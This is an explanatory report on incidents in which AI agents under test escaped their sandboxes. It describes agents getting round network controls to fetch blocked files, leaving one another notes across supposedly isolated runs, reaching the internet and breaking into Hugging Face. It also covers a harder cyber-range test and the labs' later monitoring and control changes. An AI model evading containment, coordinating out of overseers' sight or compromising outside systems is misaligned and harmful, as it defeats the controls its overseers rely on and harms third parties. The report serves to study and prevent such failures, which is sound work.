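OpenAI had more than two months of warnings, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. On 8 May an agent that needed blocked web files for its task tried to get round the network controls. By 13 May agents were leaving each other notes, and by 26 May some had reached the internet, which an internal team noticed at around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

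By late May, someone who had seen all this evidence could have predicted that agents given impossible tasks would keep using the shared server to look for a way out. They could hardly have predicted that agents would break into Hugging Face in particular, but they didn't need to know the target to stop the tests.

There were also warnings from other companies. According to The Decoder, METR's Frontier Risk Report had documented dozens of agent incidents across the major AI companies. AISI began its test four days after OpenAI's public disclosure. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The Ariane engineers made a similar mistake when they kept an assumption that had been true of a less powerful rocket.

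The laboratories' accounts mention alerts and judgements about risk, but no forecast of how often agents would act on real systems if they could reach them.

### Changes to the tests and to the models

| Organisation | Changes to the environment | Work on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | More monitoring of test transcripts, stricter checks on contractors | More training against the lengths to which Mythos 5 went |
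| OpenAI | Less network access, independent barriers, automated attacks on its own test environments | A new test of how often models compromise systems outside the task |
| AISI | Finer network controls, live monitoring, checks that tasks have a permitted solution | The September simulation |

OpenAI's automated attacks test whether the environment's barriers hold. Its new evaluation and AISI's simulation test whether a model would try to cross them. A laboratory needs both kinds of test, because a model's good behavior may be the only protection when a barrier has an unknown flaw. OpenAI runs the automated attacks with its existing models, so the next model may find a flaw that they missed.

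OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. It made this claim after studying the incident, so the claim is weaker evidence than detecting a new incident would be. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, as the one on 27 June showed. When there is a serious alert, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

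In December, AISI published results from a harder test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI had spent five months building it and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its uninterrupted runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

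The environment again differed from its description. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error had given the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. That makes it harder to say how far off the prediction was. The network also had no human defenders, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). But this time AISI had turned off internet access, so the setup error did not give the models a route to anyone else's computers.

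### The four questions

OpenAI had listed uncontrolled network traffic as a risk, and the shared server was one of its precautions. It does not list communication between supposedly isolated agents among the risks its controls were meant to address. Anthropic and Irregular knew that isolation mattered, but neither had checked every route to the internet before the tests began.

Most of the measurements were made after the incidents. AISI measured how often agents took unsanctioned actions on one set of tasks with internet access, but the runs influenced one another. Anthropic gives the number of break-ins but not the number of connected runs, so a rate can't be calculated. Neither figure shows how often agents cause harm in ordinary use.

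The investigators can explain much of what happened at OpenAI. The agents worked persistently on impossible tasks, could reach a shared server and learned from one another. This explanation is enough to identify dangerous tests, but not to calculate the chance that a new model will escape from one, because that chance depends on flaws nobody has found yet.

AISI's prediction about Zero Energy was specific enough to test, and it proved wrong. But it covered only what models could do inside a simulated network, not what they would do if they reached a real one. To test a prediction of that behaviour, a laboratory would have to state beforehand how many runs it expects to include an attempt to leave the permitted area, then count the runs that do, with barriers that would contain the models even if the forecast is wrong.
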